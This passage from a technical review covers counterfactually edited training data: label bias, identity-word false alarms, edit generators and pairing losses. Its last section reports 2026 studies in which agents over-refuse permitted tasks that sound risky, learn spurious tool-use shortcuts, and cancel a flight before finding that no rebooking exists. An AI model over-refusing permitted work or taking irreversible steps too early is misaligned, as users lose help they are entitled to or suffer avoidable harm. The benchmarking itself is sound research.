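A made-up example shows why reversing the label does not cancel this clue. Suppose 40 original hypotheses contain "no" and 30 of them are contradictions. Editors then insert "no" into 60 other hypotheses to turn them into contradictions, and remove it whenever they need a different label. In the combined set, 90 of the 100 hypotheses with "no" are contradictions, so the share has risen from 75% to 90%. "Horror" stopped predicting the verdict of a film review because editors left it in place, whereas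 "no" ends up mostly in contradictions because editors add and remove it to change the label.

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner and colleagues work out how often an edit should change the label. Suppose a share *p* of the original texts containing some word are positive, the editors leave the word alone, and an edit changes the label with probability *s*. Among the edited texts with that word, the positive share is then:

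*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*s*

If *p* is 0.8 and every edit changes the label, the share among edited examples is 0.2, so the word predicts the opposite label just as strongly. If half the edits change the label, the share is 0.5 and the word doesn't help predict the label. Gardner and colleagues therefore recommend changing the label in about half of all edits, regardless of which words change. For instance, some editors would add "no" to a hypothesis without changing its label.

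Gardner and colleagues checked this on the expert edits in two contrast sets. For a typical word in the edited BoolQ questions, 43% of edits had changed the answer, and almost no word was still a statistically significant clue. In the film reviews, every edit had changed the verdict, and the edited reviews contained about as many clues as the originals. Training on originals and edits together would cancel many of these clues, as it does for "horror". The proof behind their advice also assumes that words change independently of one another, which they admit is unrealistic for human edits.

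Language models also add biases when they write inference data. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three models the instructions that SNLI's writers had received. In the data from Mistral 7B, 94% of hypotheses with "not" were contradictions. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, usually to contradict a caption about some other activity. A BERT classifier given only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on the three datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI. These models wrote new hypotheses rather than minimal edits, but the results show that replacing human editors with a language model doesn't guarantee more varied wording.

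One remedy is to keep the phrase that predicts the label and edit the other sentence. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, started from phrases such as "nobody is", which appears in 1,784 SNLI hypotheses, all labelled as contradictions. GPT-5-mini then rewrote the premises so that the same hypotheses received different labels. A small model was trained on 14,631 of these edits, their originals and a changing sample of ordinary SNLI examples. It labelled both the original and the edit correctly in 81.0% of test pairs, up from 63.5%, while its accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples fell by about a point, to 88.4%. The same process generated the test pairs, so some of the gain may come from training on GPT-5-mini's style of editing.

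### Word overlap

A second shortcut in inference is to assume that a hypothesis follows if most of its words appear in the premise. This often works, but "the dog chased the cat" does not imply that the cat chased the dog. Joshi and He looked at pairs in which more than 90% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise. Entailment was more common among these pairs in CAD than in the originals.

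Minimal editing probably encourages this, because the easiest way to make a hypothesis follow from the premise is often to delete whatever the premise doesn't support. In one of Kaushik and colleagues' examples, the premise describes a woman washing dishes on a river bank, and the hypothesis adds that she is camping. The editor removed "while camping", which left a sentence made up almost entirely of words from the premise.

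It's unclear whether this made models any worse. On HANS, a test of sentence pairs with misleading word overlap, models trained on either kind of data got less than 10% of the non-entailment examples right. Huang and colleagues dropped the test because their models scored below 3%. With scores that low, a further loss would be hard to detect.

### How varied and how recognisable the edits were

Huang and colleagues counted about 70% as many distinct word sequences in CAD as in ordinary data of equal size, which gives a rough measure of what the edits left out. Those totals include the original pairs, so the gap is larger for the edits alone. Adding about 6,600 edits to the 1,700 originals contributed 21,000 new four-word sequences, or 3.2 per edit. If the originals are typical of SNLI, going from 1,700 to 8,300 ordinary pairs contributes about 5.9 per pair, so an edit added a little over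 half as many new sequences as an ordinary pair.

The two editors of each film review also overlapped little in what they changed. Kaushik and colleagues found that, on average, both editors had changed 25.5% of the places that either had changed. This share was 41.6% in reviews of up to 50 words. If both editors changed the same number of places, the 25.5% average means that each changed about 41% of the places the other did.

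Low agreement between editors can help training by adding variety, since different people found different ways to reverse a verdict. But it also suggests that the edit to any one review may be incomplete, because one editor may have left words untouched that another would have changed. The final dataset contains only one of the two editors' versions, so a model never trains on the other.

BERT distinguished edited film reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy, and a model that can do this can still use the shortcut that the edits were meant to remove. If 80% of the original reviews containing "horror" are negative and 80% of the edited ones are positive, the model can predict "negative" for those that look original and "positive" for those that look edited. With a detector as accurate as BERT, this rule would be right about 66% of the time if the detector's mistakes were unrelated to the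 review's verdict, compared with 50% for a model that used the word but ignored the editing.

The gains on Amazon, Yelp and Twitter suggest that the film-review models did not rely heavily on this shortcut. No one had edited those texts, so the shortcut would have worked there much as it does for a model trained on originals.

The inference edits were harder to recognise. BERT scored 64.8% on edited premises and 69.7% on edited hypotheses, while always answering "edited" scores 66.7%. These edits also strengthened the negation clue, so a dataset can pass a test of whether its edits look natural and still contain words that give away the label.

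### Identity words and harmless posts

A further problem in detecting hateful or sexist posts is that the words editors change may be relevant to the label without determining it. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2021) used word lists to classify the edits in existing datasets by type. The lists gave the right type for 89 of the 100 pairs checked.

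Of the edits that made a sexist post harmless, 79% changed a gendered word. One replaced "Females" with "AI" in "Females should not commentate on sport". The sexism dataset has no edits that make a harmless post sexist, so a model trains on many pairs that mention women only in the sexist version. Hate-speech edits were more mixed, with 55% changing a word that expresses feeling or evaluation and 23% changing an identity term, such as the name of a religious or ethnic group.

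For the same amount of training data, models did better on posts from other sources when some of the data was edited. BERT's macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) rose from 0.56 to 0.66 on sexism and from 0.63 to 0.66 on hate speech. Simpler classifiers also gave more weight to gendered and identity words after training on CAD. Sen and colleagues counted this as an improvement because these words are closer to the meaning of sexism and hate speech than chance associations such as "football".

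But many harmless posts mention women or Muslims, including posts by people reporting abuse. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) tested whether CAD makes models more likely to flag these posts as sexist or hateful. The study trained BERT and logistic regression, a simple classifier that weighs individual words, either on original posts alone or on a mix of original and edited posts. Edited posts made up half of the mix for hate speech and a quarter for sexism.

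They tested the models on real posts from other sources that contain identity or gendered words, and on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test cases written to catch particular mistakes. From HateCheck, the sexism models got only the cases about women. Each cell below gives the result with original posts, then with CAD.

| Test and model | Harmless posts flagged | Harmful posts missed | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
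| Sexism, real posts, BERT | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% | 0.57 → 0.65 |
| Sexism, real posts, logistic regression | 19% → 29% | 71% → 56% | 0.51 → 0.56 |
| Hate speech, real posts, BERT | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% | 0.60 → 0.65 |
| Hate speech, real posts, logistic regression | 12% → 31% | 93% → 53% | 0.40 → 0.58 |
| Sexism, HateCheck, BERT | 32% → 49% | 57% → 41% | 0.49 → 0.53 |
| Sexism, HateCheck, logistic regression | 32% → 60% | 65% → 32% | 0.44 → 0.53 |
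| Hate speech, HateCheck, BERT | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% | 0.67 → 0.88 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck, logistic regression | 45% → 50% | 47% → 28% | 0.52 → 0.61 |

Training on CAD increased the share of harmless posts flagged in seven of the eight comparisons, even though overall performance improved in all eight. On real posts about women, BERT flagged about 220 more of the 1,046 harmless posts, but also caught about 365 more of the 1,178 sexist ones. That trade-off might be acceptable to a platform that sends flagged posts to a human moderator, but not to one that punishes people for them. An agent that made the same kind of error would be overcautious.

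Sen and colleagues attribute the false alarms to models that focus on identity words and ignore their context. These figures alone don't prove that, because any classifier that becomes quicker to flag posts will raise more false alarms and miss fewer harmful posts. One way to check whether a classifier has become better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones is to subtract the share of harmless posts it flags from the share of harmful posts it flags. On real posts, CAD raised this difference for BERT from 20 to 30 points on sexism and from 20 to 33 on hate speech, so BERT had improved. On HateCheck's cases about women, the difference was 11 points before and 10 after, so BERT had mostly become quicker to flag posts.

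Better evidence of bias comes from posts with gendered words from the same source as the training data. Sen and colleagues compared logistic regression trained only on original posts with a version trained on a set in which 20% of the posts were edits that changed gendered words. On these test posts, the version trained with edits flagged 35% of harmless posts instead of 24%, and missed slightly more sexist posts, 28% instead of 26%. A general increase in flagging can't explain both changes, because it would have reduced the share of sexist posts missed.

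The exception in the table also supports their explanation. BERT trained on hate-speech edits flagged far fewer of HateCheck's harmless cases as hateful. For example, it no longer flagged "I absolutely adore Muslims". More than half of the hate-speech edits changed words that express feeling or evaluation, so the training data mentioned the same group both with and without hostility.

Mixing types of edits helped for the same reason. Sen and colleagues trained further models on edits of gendered or identity words, on other edits such as negations, or on equal numbers of both. On HateCheck, the models trained only on edits of gendered or identity words raised the most false alarms. For hate speech, training on the mixture reduced false alarms without lowering the overall score.

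Edits that turn harmless posts into hateful ones can strengthen the association too. Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, found that these edits often added an identity term, and that the resulting examples were easier for models to learn. When making sexist posts harmless, ChatGPT and human editors both tended to delete gendered words, although ChatGPT changed about 12 words per post and people only two or three. In a manual check of 100 ChatGPT edits for each task, 14% of the sexism edits and 42% of the hate-speech edits had not changed the correct label.

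## Attempts to get more from edited pairs

Human editors changed too narrow a range of features and kept reusing the same words. Training also discarded the link between an original and its edited version, because the examples were shuffled without marking which ones were paired. To fix the first problem, some researchers had programs write the edits, hoping for more variety at a lower cost. To fix the second, others kept the human edits but changed the training objective, the quantity that training minimises, so that it used the link between the two versions.

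### Style transfer against human editors

Style transfer programs change one attribute of a text, such as its sentiment, while keeping the rest of the content. Kaushik and colleagues used four of these programs, published between 2017 and 2020, to reverse the sentiment of the IMDb reviews. They then trained four kinds of classifier on the originals plus the rewrites.

| OOD test and classifier | Ordinary reviews, equal number | Best of four style-transfer programs | Human edits |
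|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, SVM | 74.5 | 74.3 | 79.3 |
| Twitter, SVM | 63.1 | 62.8 | 66.8 |
| Yelp, SVM | 81.9 | 81.3 | 85.6 |
| Amazon, BERT | 80.0 | 78.4 | 83.3 |
| Twitter, BERT | 72.6 | 79.3 | 82.8 |
| Yelp, BERT | 84.3 | 84.7 | 86.6 |

*Accuracy in per cent. The test sets have equal numbers of positive and negative texts, so the figures differ from those in the first study of these reviews.*

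Human edits did best in all 12 combinations of classifier and test set. Kaushik and colleagues write that style transfer "often" did better than an equal number of ordinary reviews, but their results show this in only 8 of 48 comparisons, six of them on Twitter. Style transfer therefore mostly failed the size-matched test that human edits passed. These programs date from before 2021, so the results are only weak evidence of what a better editor could do.

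### Machine-written edits with human labels

*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) trained the language model GPT-2 to edit sentences, using about 186,000 pairs of similar sentences. The user can choose one of eight edit types, such as negation or insertion, and use blanks to mark where the change should go. Given "It is great for kids" and the negation type, the model can produce "It is not great for children".

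Polyjuice is not built for any particular task, so it cannot determine whether an edit changes the label. As *AutoCAD* (2022) points out, people still have to label its output. But labelling is much faster than editing. Crowd workers took a median of 10 seconds to label each edit, or about 36 seconds per usable edit once Wu and colleagues had removed careless workers and clumsy sentences. Kaushik and colleagues' editors needed about two minutes per edit. Bowman and colleagues' annotators took three to four minutes to write three new hypotheses, so labelling a usable machine edit may take roughly half as long as writing a new inference example. That is a rough comparison between different workers, but it puts the ratio below the 0.6 at which edits became worthwhile for yes/no questions.

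Wu and colleagues compared training sets of equal size. For sentiment, they trained RoBERTa on 4,000 ordinary sentences from film reviews plus either 2,000 more of these or 2,000 machine edits. The edits raised accuracy from 88.9% to 90.7% on one collection of tweets, from 84.8% to 86.4% on another, and from 92.2% to 94.0% on the IMDb contrast set. On Yelp and Amazon book reviews, the gain was half a point or less.

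For natural language inference, they added 1,574 examples to 20,000 ordinary ones. Accuracy on the two MNLI test sets was 86.1% and 86.6% with ordinary additions, 86.0% and 86.4% with machine edits, and 86.6% and 85.6% with human edits, so neither kind of edit clearly helped. Machine edits did help on some tests of particular skills, raising the score on one from 54.5% to 57.7%.

Even to get these gains, Wu and colleagues had to target the edits at chosen patterns, such as prepositions. In a pilot, randomly chosen edits were apparently no better than the same amount of ordinary data on inference and on detecting duplicate questions. The benefit also disappeared when edits made up too much of the data, for instance when there were as many edits as originals. The human-edited datasets all have at least that share of edits.

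### Borrowing words from other texts

*CORE* is designed to generate varied edits. A search model, trained on human-edited pairs, searches about 8 million sentences from reviews for ones that express the opposite verdict to the original. GPT-3 is given the main words of those sentences, the instructions that Kaushik and colleagues gave their editors, and four worked examples, and it uses the words to edit the original. For natural language inference, a similar search of about 7 million excerpts supplies the words.

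GPT-3 on its own changed the MNLI hypothesis "My taxes are $135" to "My taxes are not $135". With CORE, which gives it words borrowed from other text, it wrote "My taxes are probably over $135". Over the whole inference dataset, 1,400 of about 9,500 edits by GPT-3 alone were negations, compared with 691 of about 9,300 with CORE.

The extra variety seems to have helped on HANS, the test with misleading word overlap. A DeBERTa model (a successor to RoBERTa) trained on MNLI scored 68.2% there. Adding GPT-3's own edits lowered the score to 64.4%, while adding CORE's raised it to 72.6%. Adding about the same number of new, unpaired examples from WaNLI, a dataset made with human supervision, gave 70.9%. On SNLI, however, the WaNLI examples gave a slightly higher score than CORE's edits, 84.9% against 84.3%.

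For film reviews, the same kind of model trained on IMDb's full training set plus 1,700 further texts.

| Added texts | SST-2 | Tweets | Yelp | IMDb contrast set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6 | 75.3 | 90.0 | 81.4 |
| Amazon film reviews | 73.2 | 69.7 | 84.5 | 82.2 |
| Human edits | 88.2 | 75.8 | 91.3 | 86.7 |
| GPT-3 edits without borrowed words | 88.4 | 75.9 | 92.3 | 83.4 |
| CORE edits | 90.8 | 78.1 | 92.0 | 84.6 |

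*Accuracy in per cent. SST-2 consists of sentences from film reviews.*

The Amazon reviews are the official size-matched baseline, but they made the model worse than adding nothing, so beating them proves little. The first row is a better comparison, because another 1,700 ordinary IMDb reviews would have enlarged the training set by only 7% and probably have barely changed the scores. Against that row, CORE gained 2.0 to 6.2 points on the three tests from other sources. Human edits outperformed CORE only on the contrast set, which closely resembles the human training data.

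The borrowed sentences can also help human annotators. In an experiment with 200 MNLI examples, annotators who saw them wrote more varied edits than those who did not, partly because they changed more of the text.

### Why wrong labels did so little harm

A manual check found that about 40% of CORE's labels were wrong. Human edits had almost no wrong labels, yet they often helped less than CORE's. Joshi and He's linear model may explain why.

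Suppose there is one edit per original, and a share *q* of the edits fail. A failed edit leaves the verdict as it was, but the text still gets the new label. The spurious features cancel as before, whether or not the edit worked. The robust features lose some of their correlation with the label, but not all of it. With *r* for the robust evidence and *s* for the spurious evidence, each scaled as before, the regression weights solve:

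2*w*ᵣ + *qw*ₛ = 1 − *q*
*qw*ᵣ + 2*w*ₛ = 0

The second equation gives *w*ₛ = −(*q*/2)*w*ᵣ, so the output is proportional to *r* − (*q*/2)*s*. With 40% of the labels wrong, this is *r* − 0.2*s*. A model trained without edits uses *r* + *s*. On test data where the spurious features are unrelated to the label, accuracy is 83.7% with the faulty edits, 84.1% with perfect edits and 76.0% with no edits.

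The calculation assumes unlimited data, complete edits and failures that occur at random. Wrong labels would do more damage in a small dataset, and they would ruin a contrast set, where every label has to be right.

### Edits that are less than minimal

Howard, Singer and colleagues questioned in *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) whether edits should be minimal. Their program lists the things a review mentions, such as "movie" or "plot devices". A version of GPT-2 trained only on texts of the opposite sentiment then writes a new sentence, while a search procedure steers it towards mentioning everything on the list. One variant also keeps the longest neutral opening of the original. A reviewer who had to rent a Dreamcast to play a game but "can't wait to buy it for PS2" becomes one who "can't recommend it for ps2 or xbox".

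In one comparison by Howard and colleagues, every training set had 8,173 sentences. In the sets with edits, 2,203 of these were edited versions.

| Edited sentences | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9 | 94.7 | 90.4 |
| Antonyms substituted by a program | 77.6 | 94.2 | 91.0 |
| Looser edits with a neutral opening | 78.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 |
| Human edits | 80.3 | 94.5 | 91.9 |

*Accuracy in per cent, averaged over 30 training runs.*

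With training sets of equal size, the looser edits kept an advantage of 1.5 points on Amazon and 0.8 on Twitter, but essentially none on Yelp. They also did well on SST-2, but that result is hard to trust because Howard and colleagues had trained the generator on all of SST-2, including its test sentences.

Edits can also stray too far from the original. When the program no longer had to mention the same things, results got worse on nearly every test. When there were several candidate edits for each review, using those closest to the original rather than those furthest from it gave scores 0.5 points higher on Amazon and 0.8 points higher on Twitter. Scores on the IMDb contrast set kept improving as the number of edits rose from 4,732 to 7,489, but Amazon scores levelled off. In a sample of 50 edits with a neutral opening, only about half had changed the sentiment, so this is another case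 where training data was useful despite many wrong labels.

Kehelella and Dutta's more recent edits, by GPT-4o-mini, also gained only about a point at equal size.

### Training on the direction of an edit

A pair of examples shows which change to the text changed the answer, information that the two labels alone don't contain. *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel, 2020) added this information to training.

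Let *xᵢ* be the list of numbers that represents a negative review, and *xⱼ* the list for its positive version. The gradient *g* = ∇*f*(*xᵢ*) is the direction in which a small change to the input would raise the model's output fastest. The editor moved the text in the direction *ĝ* = *xⱼ* − *xᵢ*. Gradient supervision penalises the model when the two directions differ:

*L*_GS = 1 − (*g* · *ĝ*) / (‖*g*‖ ‖*ĝ*‖)

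The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so the loss is 0 when they match and 1 when they are at right angles. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus this one multiplied by a weight λ.

For example, suppose a review has two features, verdict and genre. An editor changes the verdict from −1 to 1 and leaves the genre alone, so *ĝ* = (2, 0). A linear model with weights of 0.6 on verdict and 0.2 on genre has a loss of 1 − 0.6/√0.4, or about 0.05. The loss is 0.29 if the two weights are equal, and it is zero only if genre has no weight.

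The same penalty applies to any robust feature that the editor did not change, such as the number of children in the pizza example. Gradient supervision increases each edit's influence on the model, so it should help when the edits change every robust feature and may do harm when they don't.

Teney and colleagues tested it on Kaushik and colleagues' data with very small models. The sentiment model averaged the word vectors of the first 32 words of each review, which left out most of the text. They also report a control in which they paired examples at random.

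| Training | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 78.6 | 61.0 | 82.8 | 46.0 |
| CAD | 80.8 | 63.1 | 87.4 | 42.4 |
| CAD with gradient supervision | 81.6 | 65.4 | 88.8 | 46.8 |
| CAD with random pairs | 47.4 | 61.2 | 57.4 | 45.7 |

*Accuracy in per cent.*

True pairs clearly matter for sentiment classification. In a separate comparison, gradient supervision also did better than training on the same number of original reviews, so extra data alone does not explain the gain. In an image-labelling experiment, using true pairs raised average precision on edited images from 64.0% to 65.2%, while using random pairs left it at 63.9%.

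The inference result is weaker. True pairs added 4.4 points and random pairs added 3.3, so most of the improvement depended little on the pairing. Teney and colleagues set λ to only 0.01 for inference, compared with 20 for sentiment. They ran no size-matched comparison for inference, and their best model was less than a point better than one trained on the originals alone.

### Keeping the features nobody edited

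In *Improving the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) added two penalties to the ordinary loss to prevent what they call myopia, in which a model attends only to the features that editors changed.

One comes from invariant risk minimisation, a method for finding features that work equally well in several datasets. Fan and colleagues treat the originals as one dataset and the CAD as another. They multiply the model's output by a number ω and work out, for each dataset *e*, how quickly the error *Rₑ* would change if ω moved away from 1:

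*L*_IRM = Σₑ ‖∇_ω *Rₑ*(ω · *M*)‖², at ω = 1

Here *M* is the model. If it relies on a feature that predicts the label well in the originals but badly in the CAD, its outputs will be too confident or too cautious on at least one of the two sets. Adjusting ω would then reduce the error on that set, so the penalty is above zero.

The other penalty compares the two texts of a pair. A classifier of this kind scores a text by comparing its internal representation *h* with one vector for each label. The part of *h* at right angles to all the label vectors, *h*⊥, has no effect on the prediction. Fan and colleagues assume that it mostly holds features irrelevant to the label, which the edit should have left alone. They therefore penalise any difference between the original and the edited text, marked with a star:

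*L*_OCD = ‖*h*⊥ − *h**⊥‖²

In the linear model, a robust feature that editors never change looks just like a spurious one, so no penalty calculated from those two datasets can distinguish them. The information needed to do so has to come from elsewhere. It may come from pretraining, or from other texts whose editors changed the feature that this editor ignored. Real edits do vary in this way, so the penalties could still work in practice.

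With human-edited reviews, the penalties raised BERT's average accuracy on three other review datasets from 89.0% to 90.1%, but lowered its accuracy on the original IMDb test from 88.9% to 84.7%. On MNLI, they raised BERT's accuracy from 63.5% to 64.7% and RoBERTa's from 71.0% to 72.7%. In an extended version, Fan and colleagues report out-of-distribution gains of 1.0% to 5.9%.

These gains are over training on CAD with the ordinary loss. Fan and colleagues also compared CAD with the same amount of ordinary data. They concluded that CAD alone was not always better, but that their method steadily improved results.

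### Contrasting a text with its own edited version

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PairCFR*, used a contrastive loss, which pulls together the internal representations of texts with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. Models train on small batches of examples, and PairCFR always puts an original and its edited versions in the same batch. For a text *i*, let *p* be another text with the same label and let *n* run over all texts in the batch with a different label, including the edited versions of *i*:

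*L*_CL = −mean over *p* of log [exp(*s*ᵢₚ/τ) / (exp(*s*ᵢₚ/τ) + Σₙ exp(*s*ᵢₙ/τ))]

The similarity *s* is the cosine between two representations, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar texts. The full loss is λ*L*_CL + (1 − λ)*L*_CE, where *L*_CE is the usual classification loss.

Suppose τ is 0.5 and a negative review has a similarity of 0.8 to another negative review, 0.9 to its edited, positive version and 0.1 to an unrelated positive review. The three exponentials are 4.95, 6.05 and 1.22, so the loss is −log(4.95/12.22), or 0.90. The edited version contributes five times as much to the sum as the unrelated review. If training lowers the edited version's similarity from 0.9 to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.40.

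The model can separate a review from its edited version using only the edited words. The unrelated reviews differ in many other ways, so training the model to separate them can teach it to use other features too. Qiu and colleagues found that larger batches, which contain more unrelated texts, improved results up to a point, then made no difference or did slight harm. For natural language inference, they got better results by leaving neutral examples out of the contrastive loss, probably because unrelated sentence pairs have little in common with one another.

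They also retrained the earlier methods on equal amounts of data. The table gives average accuracy on four OOD sentiment tests and on five inference tests (two from MNLI and three stress tests).

| Training | BERT, sentiment | RoBERTa, sentiment | BERT, inference | RoBERTa, inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 85.4 | 87.1 | 52.4 | 64.7 |
| Ordinary data, better of two contrastive methods | 86.4 | 89.5 | 52.4 | 65.9 |
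| CAD | 86.3 | 87.7 | 52.7 | 63.8 |
| CAD with gradient supervision | 86.6 | 88.2 | 54.2 | 65.1 |
| CAD with Fan and colleagues' penalties | 86.3 | 89.0 | 54.8 | 64.7 |
| PairCFR | 87.7 | 89.9 | 55.6 | 66.8 |

PairCFR beats ordinary data of equal size by 2.1 to 3.2 points, but the ordinary data in the top row is used without a contrastive loss, so that comparison changes both the data and the loss. The second row, which adds a contrastive loss to ordinary data, is a fairer baseline. Against it, PairCFR still gains 3.1 points for BERT on inference but only 0.4 for RoBERTa on sentiment. Much of the apparent benefit of edited pairs comes from contrastive training. The other two methods match or beat the top row, but with RoBERTa neither reaches the second row. A smaller model trained with Fan and colleagues' penalties scored 47.6% on inference, below the 50.9% for ordinary data.

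Qiu and colleagues also tested the effect of pairing alone. They kept the edits and the contrastive loss, but shuffled the examples so that an original and its edited version rarely shared a batch. Restoring the pairs added about 0.5 to 1.4 points across four models and two tasks, a small gain in every case.

One of their results is less impressive than it looks because nearly all of the gain comes from a single stress test. T5, another pretrained model, averaged 64.5% with 8,300 examples of CAD and 61.2% with 20,000 ordinary ones. On that stress test, the CAD model scored 67.1% and the other model 52.9%. On the two MNLI tests, the CAD model was ahead by 1.5 and 0.2 points, which is still respectable for less than half the data.

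A new objective also doesn't reliably undo the bias that editors added. On the negation stress test, CAD lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 52.5% to 45.8%, and PairCFR raised it to 55.2%. BERT's accuracy fell from 41.0% to 35.4% with CAD and recovered only to 39.2% with PairCFR.

### Minimally revised pairs in preference training

Current language models learn from another kind of pair. In preference training, a reward model gives a score *r* to each of two answers to the same question, and a person or another model has marked answer *a* as better than answer *b*. The usual loss is:

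*L* = −log σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))

The function σ turns the difference between the answers' scores into a probability. This loss uses the pairing by design, since it depends only on that difference.

If the score is a weighted sum of features, each training step changes each weight in proportion to how much the two answers differ on that feature. If the better answer is correct and long, and the worse one is wrong and short, the step raises the weight on length along with the weight on correctness. If the better answer is a revision of the worse one that only fixes the mistake, the weight on length doesn't change.

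That is less than edited pairs achieve in classification, where training on both versions of a review reduces an existing weight on genre. In preference training, a feature shared by both answers cancels out, so training leaves its weight unchanged. A reward model that already favours long answers would still favour them after training on any number of minimally revised pairs of equal length. Correcting this would require pairs that differ in length, with the shorter answer being better in at least some of them.

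This follows from the formula for a linear score. In a neural network, features share parameters, so training on one can affect another. The experiments with Polyjuice, CORE, looser edits and new objectives all used classifiers, and Qiu and colleagues leave larger language models to future work.

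## Experiments with tool-using agents and paired states

Two studies from 2026 found that agents learn shortcuts, even though they might seem to need them less than the classifiers in the text experiments did. An agent takes several steps, sees the result of each one and can often look up a fact it lacks.

### Shortcuts in trained agents

A common way to train an agent is to record a stronger model doing many tasks and then fine-tune a smaller model to imitate the recorded steps. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, tested whether the smaller model learns what the tools do or only which commands to type. They renamed the actions in 16 test environments, once with synonyms and once with meaningless symbols. The tasks and the written descriptions of what each action does stayed the same, so an agent that relies on the descriptions should do about as well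 as before.

AgentLM-14b, a model trained on such recordings, scored 61.2 on a simulated online shop with the original names, but 4.4 and 3.1 on two versions with new names. Some trained agents kept calling actions by their old names. Models without this training were mostly stable, although GPT-5-mini fell from 36.2 to 1.3 on one of the renamed versions. The new names may therefore have made that version harder for all models, trained or not.

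A cleaner comparison uses the same model before and after fine-tuning. These are the success rates on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks.

| Model | Original names | First renaming | Second renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 46.0 | 47.0 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 51.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, before | 50.5 | 49.0 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, after | 55.0 | 44.0 | 36.0 |

Fine-tuning raised scores by about 5 points with the names used in training and lowered them by 5 to 14.5 points with other names. This is one of the worse cases. In other environments, the fine-tuned models often still outperformed the originals after the renaming, so they had also learned something about the tools.

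Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and training favours the ones that score well, can also create shortcuts. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on 500 factual questions, where web search helps, and 500 maths problems, where running Python code helps. They attached an irrelevant tag, such as a made-up web-index number, to every factual question. After training, adding that tag to school maths problems raised the rate of web searches from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%, so the change would barely show in a test of final answers alone.

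The tag plays the same role as "horror" in the film reviews. Tagging the maths problems, however, did not teach the agent to run Python on factual questions. The agent had barely improved at maths during training, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a shortcut forms only for a tool the agent has learned to use well. Their suggestion is based on one task the agent learned and one it didn't. Penalising the agent for every tool call that a judging model classed as unnecessary removed the tag's effect.

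### Apparent risk and permission

The most worrying shortcut for an agent that can do damage is to judge a task by how dangerous it sounds. *AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) varies apparent risk and permission separately. Each family of tasks has four versions with the same tools and broadly the same workflow.

| | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks routine** | Ordinary work | A harmful action disguised as ordinary work |
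| **Looks risky** | Harmless work described in alarming terms | An openly harmful task |

A language model starts from the openly harmful task, disguises it, writes the closest safe version, and then adds alarming language to the safe version without changing what the agent has to do. The full collection has 2,787 families, and the main test uses 1,000 of them, or 4,000 tasks.

Human annotators' judgements matched the families' intended labels, safe or unsafe, 99.1% of the time, and 98.0% confirmed the contrast between the disguised harmful task and the alarming harmless one. The check on the scoring is weaker. A language model rates each run from 0 to 3, and a 2 or 3 is a pass. Human ratings of helpfulness were within one point of the model's in 91.0% of cases, but this counts a 1 and a 2 as agreement even though only the 2 is a pass.

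| Model | Completes risky-looking permitted tasks | Blocks routine-looking forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

GPT-5.5 blocks almost every disguised harmful action but completes fewer than a third of the permitted tasks that sound risky. The tasks don't seem too difficult, since the "uncensored" version of Qwen, presumably altered to refuse less, completes 90.2% of them. Most of the ordinary version's failures are therefore probably due to over-caution. GPT-5.5's level of caution also seems unnecessary for safety, since Kimi K3 blocks the same share of forbidden actions and completes twice as many permitted tasks.

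In these families, the instruction changes along with the permission, so they are not quite state pairs. The results show that alarming words make models less likely to proceed, but not whether a model would respond to one changed fact when the instruction stays the same.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks in which a single change to the instruction, the tools or the environment means that the agent should refuse or ask instead of acting. In 97 of the pairs, the agent can discover the reason only by using its tools. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models scored below 50%. Some agents recognised the problem too late. For example, when asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, they cancelled the flight before finding that no suitable seat existed.

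*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in long conversations with users who gradually push for something forbidden. It also includes "safe twins", matched versions in which the policy permits the action. In preliminary results, over-refusal ranges from 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 33% for Mistral Large 3. Mistral Large 3 also has the highest rate of unsafe completions, 58% against 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a model that often refuses permitted actions can also often carry out forbidden ones.

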